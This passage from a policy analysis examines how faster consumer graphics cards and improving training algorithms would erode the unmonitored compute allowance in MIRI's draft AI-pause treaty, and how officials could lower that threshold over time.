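| Exempt gaming cards, with a limit on stockpiles | Below about eight H100-equivalents, where counting starts to catch ordinary businesses | Bulk buyers and distributors; hobbyists with used data-center chips | Leaves homes with more computing power than the allowance permits others |
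| Cap and trade production | Any, but only alongside a limit on each holding | Everyone who buys a new device, through higher prices | Does not stop one rich buyer from accumulating cards |
| Redesign chips so that they cannot train AI | Below about one H100-equivalent, if governments start years ahead | Programmers, students and small studios | Old cards remain in use, and the restriction may fail |

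## How fast better consumer hardware erodes the allowance

The MIRI draft fixes its limit at 15,824 TFLOP/s, equivalent to 16 H100s, while gaming cards keep getting faster. Hardware at the limit needs about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP whether its chips date from 2022 or 2035, so newer chips alone don't make it more dangerous, though better training methods could. But faster cards could put that much computing power in more people's hands. In 2025, its typical owner was a company or a well-funded laboratory. If an ordinary gaming PC eventually reaches the limit, governments will have to either monitor gamers or raise the limit, and a higher limit would let everyone else train faster too.

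Progress in hardware also adds to the total that nobody monitors, which a limit on each holding doesn't restrict.

### When a single gaming card reaches the limit

If a device gets faster by the same percentage every year, this formula gives the time it takes to reach the allowance:

years = ln(allowance ÷ today's device) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth factor is 1.28 for a device that gets 28% faster each year. An RTX 5090, at 0.42 H100-equivalents, would have to become 37.8 times as fast to reach 16 H100-equivalents. At 28% a year, that would take ln(37.8) / ln(1.28) = 3.63 / 0.247 = 14.7 years.

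The growth rate is hard to choose because it varies so much between generations. Nvidia released the RTX 3090 in September 2020 with a TPP of about 2,270. The RTX 4090 more than doubled that to about 5,285 in October 2022, but the RTX 5090 reached just 6,704 in January 2025, a gain of 27% in 2.3 years, or 11% a year. Over both generations, the top card got about 28% faster each year.

The two generations differ so much mainly because of how the chips are made. For the RTX 4090, Nvidia moved from a Samsung manufacturing process to a much denser one at TSMC. It stayed with nearly the same process for the RTX 5090 and got most of the extra speed by building a bigger chip. The chip's area grew by 23%, its power draw by 28% and the card's list price by 25%, so speed per dollar and speed per watt hardly changed. Nvidia can't repeat that many times, because the 750-square-millimeter chip is already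 close to the largest that current factories can print in one piece, and the card already draws 575 watts.

AI hardware in general has improved faster than this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because operators adopted more efficient chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys 43% more speed each year. The table shows when one top gaming card would reach each allowance at these rates, counting from January 2025.

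| Growth rate taken from | Yearly gain | Reaches 8 H100-equivalents | Reaches 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | 11% | 28 years (2053) | 35 years (2060) |
| RTX 3090 to RTX 5090 | 28% | 12 years (2036) | 15 years (2039) |
| AI supercomputers, speed per watt | 34% | 10 years (2035) | 12 years (2037) |
| Chips in general, speed per dollar | 43% | 8 years (2033) | 10 years (2035) |

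The 28% rate is probably the best guide to a single card because it covers one very good generation and one poor one, though two generations are not much evidence. A drafter who relied only on the latest generation would expect the limit of 16 to last until 2060, but one more improvement like that of 2022 would make that forecast wrong.

Doubling the allowance from eight to 16 delays the crossing by only 2.8 years at 28% annual growth, and by less than two years at 43%. The delay is the same no matter how fast today's cards are.

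### Why speed per card and speed per dollar differ

Speed per dollar measures how much speed a buyer can get for a fixed budget, in one card or several. Size, heat and power limit the speed of a single card much more than the total speed a budget can buy. The manufacturer also decides how much of any saving to pass on to customers, and buyers of Nvidia's top gaming card have received almost none of it since 2022.

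Speed per dollar is arguably the more important measure for the allowance, because the draft adds up all the chips in one place. The 37 RTX 5090s it permits cost about $74,000 at list price. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same computing power would cost about $12,000 in 2030 and $2,000 in 2035. Within a decade, the argument that few individuals can afford a full allowance would no longer hold. The top gaming card has lagged far behind the general trend, so these dates are closer to the earliest plausible ones than to a forecast.

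Competition for factory space may keep consumer prices from falling that quickly. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is TSMC's supply of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. TSMC also makes the chips in Nvidia's gaming cards, and Nvidia earns far more from a wafer of data-center chips than from a wafer of gaming chips. While demand for AI remains this strong, Nvidia has little reason to sell gamers more computing power for less money. Chipmakers also can't relieve the shortage quickly. According to CNAS, they hesitate to expand because new factories are slow and expensive to build, and because they remember overbuilding to meet demand after the pandemic.

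Consumer cards could also get faster suddenly, without any improvement in manufacturing. The RTX 5090 runs at half speed when it keeps running totals in 32 bits. If that is one of the deliberate limits that IAPS describes, Nvidia could remove it from a later card and double the speed of ordinary training. That would equal nearly three years of progress at 28% a year, without changing the card's TPP.

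### Ordinary owners would notice earlier

The dates in the table are for a single card, but people own more than one device, and the draft has a lower threshold that cards will cross much sooner. Under that threshold, governments would monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A single top gaming card would pass that mark in mid-2028 at 28% a year, in 2027 at 43%, and by 2033 even at 11%. From then on, a rule meant to catch people collecting data-center chips would put every buyer of the best gaming card into the sales records, though very few of those records would interest an inspector.

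Cafés, studios and families would follow, just by continuing to buy the same kind of equipment that they buy now. The household described earlier has 1.05 H100-equivalents. If it regularly replaced all its devices and the computing power of new ones rose by 28% a year, it would pass a limit of eight H100-equivalents in about eight years and a limit of 16 in 11 years. An editor's workstation with four top cards would pass 16 in nine years.

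At recent growth rates, a single gaming card would take decades to reach the draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Nvidia gave both the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090 24 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090 has 32. That is a rise of a third in more than four years, or about 7% a year, and at that rate a card would reach the limit in 56 years. If we count only the step from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, the rate is 13% a year and the time is 29 years. If the limit were halved to 640 gigabytes, to match an allowance of eight H100s, the two rates would give 45 and 24 years.

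These forecasts are weak because the amount of memory on a gaming card is largely a commercial choice. Nvidia already sells the same chip with 96 gigabytes on a professional card. It could triple the memory of its gaming cards in one generation if it stopped protecting sales of its more expensive products, or if a competitor forced it to.

The largest shared memory in a desktop Mac with Apple's own chips rose from 128 gigabytes in 2022 to 512 in 2025, or 59% a year. If inspectors counted shared memory in full, one Mac would reach the 1,280-gigabyte limit after another two years at that pace, or after about seven years at the 13% rate. So the first consumer machine to exceed the MIRI limit on its own may well be a large-memory desktop that is rather slow at training, not a gaming PC. The drafters should decide how to count shared memory before then.

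The internet café could cross the threshold right away, because Nvidia already sells 16-gigabyte cards. If the owner replaced the café's 100 RTX 5070s with them, it would have 1,600 gigabytes of memory and need monitoring.

### The world's consumer machines together

None of this measures the combined computing power of all the unmonitored machines. Published figures on AI hardware are little help, because they mostly exclude consumer devices. Epoch AI, for instance, leaves gaming cards out of its estimate of Nvidia's AI chips. At the end of 2025 it put the world's stock of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. By MIRI's rough ratio of three to ten consumer machines per H100, matching that would take 47 million to 157 million gaming PCs, and the world may well have that many.

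Matching the total computing power on paper is very different from training a model with it. Plan A estimates that a frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in existence, which is hundreds of millions of devices. Alexander's summary doesn't give the planners' assumptions about the size of the model, the length of the run or the speed lost to slow connections. The number of devices needed depends heavily on all three. For example, a group willing to train for two years instead of one would need half as many. Even a tenth of Plan A's number would be extremely conspicuous today, but the estimate is too vague to show how much margin remains.

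Plan A's warning level, consumer production at about twice its present rate, is also vaguer than it looks. Alexander expects to reach it in the mid-2030s on current trends, which implies growth of about 8% a year. He fairly contrasts this with the growth of AI computing, since the total capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. But 8% is lower than every rate in the table above. If factories made the same number of devices each year, and each year's devices were 11% faster than the previous year's, the computing power they shipped would double in under seven years. At 28%, it would double in less than three, before the end of 2029.

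Alexander mentions production in one sentence and computing power in the next, so he may be counting devices. Or he may be right about computing power, since phones and cheap laptops make up most of the total and could be improving more slowly than top gaming cards. A government using this warning level would have to decide whether to measure devices or computing power. If it counted devices, it could miss a large rise in computing power.

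The level seems cautious, because doubling the world's stock of consumer hardware would only lower the share needed for today's frontier model to between 2.5% and 5%, and collecting that much hardware would still be impossible to hide. A government might reasonably act that early anyway, because redesigned chips would take years to reach people's homes.

### How much training happens over the internet

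Some developers already train models on machines connected over the internet, and their results show how much of this theoretical computing power anyone can use. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as Grok 4. The resulting models were weak. INTELLECT-1, one of the largest by computation, would score around 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

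The gap has been closing quickly. The largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs in data centers have recently grown fivefold. If both trends held, they would meet in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last, because the networks would run out of computers to recruit. It compares them with two older projects:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took.
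- **Bitcoin's** network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times larger than Grok 4's.

Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would sustain the present trend for three to six years. It thinks the networks are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. Even with equal computation, training over slow links would make their models somewhat worse.

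That is reassuring for anyone worried about the frontier, but if a pause stopped companies from making larger models, networks growing 20-fold a year would reach the size of today's largest runs in a little over two years. The MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is lower than those runs. Templar, the fastest active network that Epoch AI found, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at which it would reach the ceiling in 13 days.

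This is less alarming than it sounds. The largest of these runs used data-center chips in different places, as Alexander points out, so they are little evidence of what gaming PCs can do, and the MIRI draft would move most data-center chips into monitored facilities. These networks also recruit contributors openly. A public network would be easy to find and plainly illegal under the draft's shared-job test. The organizers of a secret one would have to recruit thousands of strangers without any of them telling the police. Still, Epoch AI is right that such projects limit what regulators can achieve by watching only large data centers.

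### Whether a pause would slow consumer chips

A pause might slow this erosion, since AI companies pay for much of the progress that later reaches gaming hardware. The big improvement in the RTX 4090 came from a better manufacturing process, and chipmakers develop new processes for the customers who will pay most for them. If those customers stopped buying chips for training, chipmakers would have less reason to develop new processes quickly. The effect would probably be modest under the MIRI draft, which allows most inference and lets factories keep producing AI chips.

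In its first few years, a pause could easily make the allowance erode faster. CNAS recounts that when carmakers canceled orders early in the pandemic, chip factories gave the capacity to other customers. If AI companies canceled orders for training chips, TSMC would have wafers to spare, and more and cheaper gaming cards would be an obvious choice for Nvidia to sell instead.

Restrictions on data centers would also give companies a reason to put AI into people's own machines. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, already argues that the United States should compete by using its large stock of AI-capable devices as well as building data centers. It says that millions of laptops and other local devices have idle AI circuits. The MIRI draft would allow people to run existing models on these devices, and those who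 did would want faster laptops with more memory. A pause could therefore increase demand for the hardware that brings ordinary owners closer to the limit.

Governments could try to hold back chip technology directly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says some easy measures could slow the advance of chips and algorithms, but stopping it entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions or a generalized slowdown of economic ...". A pause lasting several decades therefore needs an allowance that still works when gaming cards are much better.

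Faster economic growth would bring all these dates forward. Rodriguez and Cox report that in Plan A's scenario the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. If the production of consumer devices only kept pace with that, it would double in less than 14 months instead of nine years. A stricter pause would avoid most of this growth but not all of it, since Rodriguez and Cox also report that AI frozen at today's abilities would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

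Growth on Plan A's scale would also let people afford more hardware. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. Even if the price of RTX 5090s never fell, that person could then afford the $74,000 for a full allowance of them about as easily as the average person can afford $370 today.

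## How better algorithms shrink the safe allowance

A limit fixed at 16 H100s lets people train more capable AI every year as training methods improve, even if chips don't. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, governments will have to lower the cluster size at which monitoring starts to a third of the previous year's to keep the same control over what people can train.

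Better algorithms close the gap between gaming cards and the safe limit much faster than better hardware does. If the speed of top gaming cards grows 28% a year, they would take about 15 years to reach 16 H100-equivalents. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the safe limit would take just over three years to fall to the speed of a card already on sale.

### From 16 chips to one gaming card

Suppose that 16 H100s is exactly the right allowance on the day an agreement begins, and that methods improve threefold a year. After one year, 5.3 H100s can do what 16 did at the start. After two years it takes 1.8, and after three only 0.6. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100, about a thirty-eighth of the allowance, so the safe limit falls to one card in:

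years = ln(37.8) ÷ ln(3) = 3.63 ÷ 1.10 = 3.3

Gaming cards also get faster, which brings the date forward. If they improve by 37% a year, a rate between the supercomputer and price trends in the hardware table, the gap between one top gaming card and the safe limit shrinks by a factor of 3 × 1.37 = 4.11 each year. The card then reaches the limit after 2.6 years.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Safe limit after 1 year (H100s) | Safe limit after 3 years (H100s) | One top card reaches it, chips unchanged | One top card reaches it, chips 37% faster each year |
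|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 10.7 | 4.7 | 9 years | 5 years |
| 3× | 5.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 6× | 2.7 | 0.07 | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 16× | 1 | 0.004 | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 60× | 0.3 | Under 0.0001 | 11 months | 10 months |

These calculations are not forecasts, and they all assume that the safe limit was exactly 16 H100s at the start. Nobody knows whether it was, but the starting limit matters far less than the yearly rate of progress. With threefold progress each year, a starting limit of 1,600 H100s, a hundred times higher, would fall to one gaming card in 7.5 years. A starting limit of eight would get there about eight months sooner than a limit of 16.

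At the crossing point, someone who ran one gaming card for two years could train a model as good as one trained with 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. That is the most capable model the MIRI draft would allow, so the safety margin would be gone, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow. The calculation also ignores memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, too little to train a large model in the usual way, so the crossing would probably come later.

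People with a full allowance of 16 H100s would be much further ahead. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years those 16 chips could do work that would have taken 432 at the start. They could match a run at the original ceiling in 27 days instead of two years.

### How researchers measure the rate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. They started from a formula for how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as the model and its training data grow:

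error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and his co-authors then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the results of real models. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. A later recalculation with newer data gave a 95% range of 1.5× to 64× for the yearly reduction in computation.

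The paper's data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in the later stages, where a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. The threefold rate is therefore useful for the period the paper covers but may be too low for recent years.

A newer method estimates progress in algorithms from test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rates 179 models from their results on 38 tests, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how much capability extra computation added within a family of models built with similar methods, then attributes the remaining improvement across all models to better methods and data. Its main estimate of that progress is 6× a year, with a range of about 2× to 50× depending on which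 family sets the baseline. The baseline for the main estimate uses only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

Scher took a more direct approach in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, published in December 2025. For each of several capability levels, he measured how quickly the least computation any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was nearly 60×.

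Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about fortyfold in a year.

A critic objected that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher left them out and still got 16× and 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to inference. Scher's results for single levels of capability ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, which is too wide for the method to give a precise number. Ho and colleagues had tried much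 the same approach, got results from 2× to 400×, and put them in an appendix as unreliable.

Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×. Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated about 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper's method could overstate progress by up to a factor of nine, because it treats all companies as equally skilled at any given time.

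*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that support a lower rate of 3× to 4× a year. They agree less than they seem to, because one concerns pre-training, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of running models. Scher concedes that the price evidence counts somewhat against the highest rates.

A drafter could reasonably treat 3× as a cautious minimum for present conditions and 10× as quite possible. At 10×, the safe limit would fall to one RTX 5090 in 19 months.

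### Catching up with a known model is easier than passing it

Scher measured how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. Progress may be slower when developers try to improve on the best model in the world.

Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable and, often, roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of the leader's larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, while using 3% of its training computation. Someone trying to build the first superintelligence would have no superintelligent model whose output they could train on.

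The rate that applies therefore depends on a hidden project's goal. The catch-up rate applies to someone who wants a private copy of an existing model, perhaps without its maker's restrictions. That kind of progress would eventually run out in a pause, because nobody would be releasing better models to copy. The largest training runs so far used about 500 times as much computation as the MIRI ceiling allows. A run at the ceiling could match the models from those runs after about 2.2 years if catch-up methods improved 16-fold a year, or after about 5.7 years if they improved threefold a year.

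After that, a project would have to make discoveries of its own, so it would be misleading to extend the 60× row of the table for many years and conclude that a phone will soon be able to train a superintelligence. Governments should still worry about the catch-up rate. If the best models at the start of a pause were safe only because companies controlled access to them, a private copy trained on 16 H100s would remove that protection.

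Scher and his critic disagreed sharply about the evidence, but their forecasts have similar implications for an allowance. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Both figures are well below the draft's ceiling for new models, and 16 H100s could do that much computation in five to seven months.

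### Whether these rates would continue during a pause

All the estimates come from a period when companies spent more on computing every year, and that growth may have caused much of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with older and newer methods at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By extrapolation, the paper attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

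If that is right, the measured rate partly reflects companies scaling up a few good ideas. A pause would stop the scaling, so the rate could fall sharply even without a ban on research. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23, a hundred thousand times as much.

Finding better algorithms by trial and error also takes computing power. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever methods would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by running many experiments and explained them afterward. Ho adds that many methods look good in small tests but fail in large ones. A hidden group with 16 H100s could test ideas but couldn't check whether they worked at the scale of the largest models.

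There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, better data may explain more of the recent progress than better algorithms do, and preparing data doesn't always require larger training runs. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. Second, a small group only needs ideas that work on 16 H100s, and it can test those on the hardware it has.

Algorithmic progress would therefore probably slow during a pause, perhaps by a lot, even without restrictions on research. If algorithms improved 1.5× a year, the safe limit would fall to the computing power of one present-day gaming card in nine years, which is still too soon for an agreement that might last decades.

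### MIRI's answer is to restrict the research

The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered machines and on better AI chips and ways of making them. A new international office would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

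Scher and colleagues mention that the office might later ban research into home devices that train AI efficiently if that research threatened verification. Such a ban would apply to chip designers, not gamers, but it could slow the improvement of gaming cards.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. First, steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. Second, progress also comes in jumps, which governments might not foresee. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and another jump of that size would lower the safe limit from 16 H100s to 2.2. Third, a quite different approach to AI might need little computing power, and limits on chips would not protect against it.

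They add that people learn from far less data than present AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people could find some of these methods by studying existing models, even if nobody trained another. This is a difficulty for MIRI's own side, because safety researchers also study the inner workings of models, and the drafters want a pause partly to give such work time. The office would have to decide which of these studies were too informative to publish.

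The draft's precedents show how such a ban could work and why people would resist it. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996. Biologists, however, agreed among themselves in 1975 to limit some genetic experiments, which suggests that a ban would work much better if researchers believed in it.

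Enforcement would depend largely on watching people. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. Governments could track a group that size, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

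The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret program with many researchers and chips, but are less sure the agencies would notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware. *The Closing Window* adds that restrictions aimed at human researchers will be far less effective if AI systems can do AI research themselves. Governments can confiscate chips but can't make people forget a published method, and the paper rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

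The ban would have to be very effective for a fixed allowance to last. For the safe limit to stay above one top gaming card for 20 years, chips and methods together could improve by at most 20% a year. If gaming cards kept to their slowest recent rate of 11%, methods could improve by only 8% a year, compared with 200% if they improved threefold each year. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of that threefold progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, would still let methods improve by about 12% a year, which is above the 8% limit.

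Even a ban on algorithm research that some researchers evaded would help a good deal. Cutting the rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 1.5× a year would add nearly six years before the safe limit reached a present-day gaming card, whereas halving the starting allowance would not slow progress already under way. Most researchers want legal jobs and recognition from their colleagues, so even a modest ban would remove much of their incentive to do the work. The case for a ban is strongest for people who already accept that the pause must last many years. For a pause of a year or two, the existing allowance might well remain safe without one.

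### Models that already run on home machines

Limiting training or banning research doesn't affect a finished model on somebody's hard drive. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with the parameters can run it on a few. According to *The Closing Window*, the files for the top open-weight models total about one terabyte. The MIRI draft allows 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory without monitoring, enough to run such a model at full size. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes and could hold it only in compressed form.

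Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, match the world's best models from six to 12 months earlier. For example, in July 2025 an updated version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of December 2024, scored 52.

That comparison includes models only up to August 2025. A newer measure from Epoch AI covers open-weight models of any size, most of them too big for a gaming card. By that measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Both figures may understate the lag. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to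 ten months on tests with private ones. If home-sized models have a similar advantage on public tests, their real lag could be well over a year.

Scher estimates that the original Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below the draft's ceiling. So a training run that the draft would permit with official approval could produce a model that matches a recent leading model and runs on a gaming PC. However, the draft's whitelist might rule out some of the techniques that made Qwen3-30B-A3B so efficient.

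People can also get more out of a finished model without further training, by using more computing power to let it work longer on each problem. Scher expects the cost to deter few attackers and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. *The Closing Window* suggests that the most demanding uses might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

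Governments can leave gamers alone as long as the models people can run at home are safe. But if someone publishes a dangerous model that fits on a gaming card, no unmonitored allowance will be small enough to keep people from running it, because even an allowance of one H100 would permit two such cards. Governments would then have to inspect homes or accept that people will run it.

The timing of a pause therefore matters as much as its rules. By Epoch AI's measure, within about a year of an agreement taking effect, a gaming PC could run models nearly as capable as the best ones that existed at the start, unless the restrictions stop developers from making these smaller versions.

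## Lowering the allowance over time

Better training methods reduce how much unmonitored computing power is safe to allow, so Scher and colleagues would let officials lower the limit without renegotiating the whole treaty. But each cut would bring the treaty closer to covering home computers, which the drafters don't want it to do.

### Who could change the number

Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff of experts, proposes changes to definitions and thresholds. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, oversees this body, and either country can veto its decisions. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General early.

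If waiting for the council's approval would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the size of cluster that needs monitoring, the limits on training or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so a single veto is enough to end it.

Ordinary changes may be easier to keep than urgent ones, which need a positive decision. Another article lets the technical body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that an ordinary change stands unless a member objects. It could therefore remain in force even if one of the two governments would rather not take a position.

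The technical body would get much of its evidence from tests. It could evaluate any model trained with official approval to see what a given amount of computation now achieves. It would also look for new ways of prompting old models, which can improve their performance without further training. All member countries would meet every three years to review the agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are reviewed every five years, and Scher and colleagues say that even three may be too long for AI.

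The time between conferences would certainly be too long if methods kept improving threefold a year, because the safe limit would fall from 16 H100s to 0.6 before the next one. To keep up, the technical body would have to halve the allowance about every seven and a half months. The 30-day power is better suited to sudden jumps like the transformer, since methods improving steadily at threefold a year gain only about 9% in 30 days.

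An urgent cut would be awkward for owners. The draft's 120-day period for moving clusters runs from the start of the agreement, and the draft gives no grace period for clusters that become covered only after a later cut. A laboratory with 12 H100s could be put over the limit, start moving its chips, and be back within the limit a month later because of a veto. Scher and colleagues want careful review of changes, partly because "overzealous actors" could otherwise inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

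They also point out that the need for consensus makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. It also makes them equally hard to tighten permanently. If Chinese officials thought a cut would hurt their laboratories more than American ones, they could block it, and the allowance would return to its old level.

### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*TIME*, 2023), Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and training runs, set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and "move it downward over the coming years" as training becomes more efficient. His one possible exception was AI trained only to solve problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but he would drop it if it complicated matters. The MIRI draft is more flexible because its Director-General could exempt activities such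 as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the main training limit.

Yudkowsky's ceiling applies to training runs, not to the chips people own, so lowering it wouldn't affect most gamers. But officials could hardly enforce it on hardware they weren't monitoring. Suppose governments cut the MIRI draft's training limit to a sixteenth, or 6.25 × 10^22 FLOP, but left the hardware allowance at 16 H100s. Those chips would reach the new limit in 46 days instead of two years. To keep the two-year margin, governments would also have to cut the allowance to one H100.

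A treaty could turn his idea into a fixed schedule of cuts, so that owners could plan ahead and governments wouldn't have to agree on each cut separately. But estimates of progress in methods differ so widely that any schedule would probably be much too fast or much too slow.

### From 16 to eight to one

How a cut affects owners depends on whether inspectors count gaming hardware. The table assumes that they do, that they count shared memory in full, and that the memory limit falls in proportion to the speed limit.

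| | Limit of 16 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 15,824 TFLOP/s | 7,912 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Memory limit | 1,280 GB | 640 GB | 80 GB |
| H100s an owner could keep | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| H200s | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| RTX 5090s | 37 | 18 | 2 |
| RTX 5070s | 106 | 53 | 6 |
| RTX PRO 6000s | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Macs or DGX Sparks with 128 GB | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| When the cut is due, if methods improve threefold a year | At the start | After 8 months | After 2.5 years |

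The cut from 16 to eight would mostly affect organizations. A university laboratory with two eight-chip H100 servers would come under monitoring. A laboratory with one such server would be exactly at the limit and could keep it unmonitored, but a laboratory with a server of eight H200s could not, because those chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The cut would also affect an internet café with 54 RTX 5070s, a studio with five workstations that each hold four RTX 5090s, and an office with two workstations that each hold four RTX PRO 6000s. The gaming household described earlier would still use only about 15% of its allowance.

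Cutting the allowance from eight to one would put that household, which has 1.05 H100-equivalents, over the limit. It would do the same to a film editor with a four-card workstation and a programmer with one large-memory Mac. A student with an RTX 5090 would be within the limit on their own, but three such students in the same dormitory could form a covered cluster. If inspectors counted the shared memory in ordinary laptops, six laptops with 16 gigabytes each would exceed the limit, and so would most offices.

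Stopping at two H100-equivalents would spare both the household and the film editor. But if methods improved threefold a year, that limit would be out of date less than eight months later.

### What gets harder as the line falls

Inspectors would need much more time to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues' staged plan allows two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. With threefold progress a year, the safe limit by then would be 1.8, so inspectors would finish looking for clusters of 16 about when they needed to start looking for clusters of two. The plan includes no way to find single H100s. It gives their registration date as "Never" and lists no detection method as even somewhat useful, though that may only mean that it was never intended to cover single chips.

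Each cut to the allowance would also take more work than the last and bring less computing power under monitoring. Most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so the first searches would cover most of the computing power, and later ones would add many small sites. Sales records wouldn't lead inspectors to all of these sites. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

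Other countries would find it especially hard to check small clusters. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the Executive Council must approve each one. That may be enough for suspected secret data centers, but it is far too few for thousands of small clusters. Foreign governments would have to trust each country to police its own small owners, even though the agreement is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

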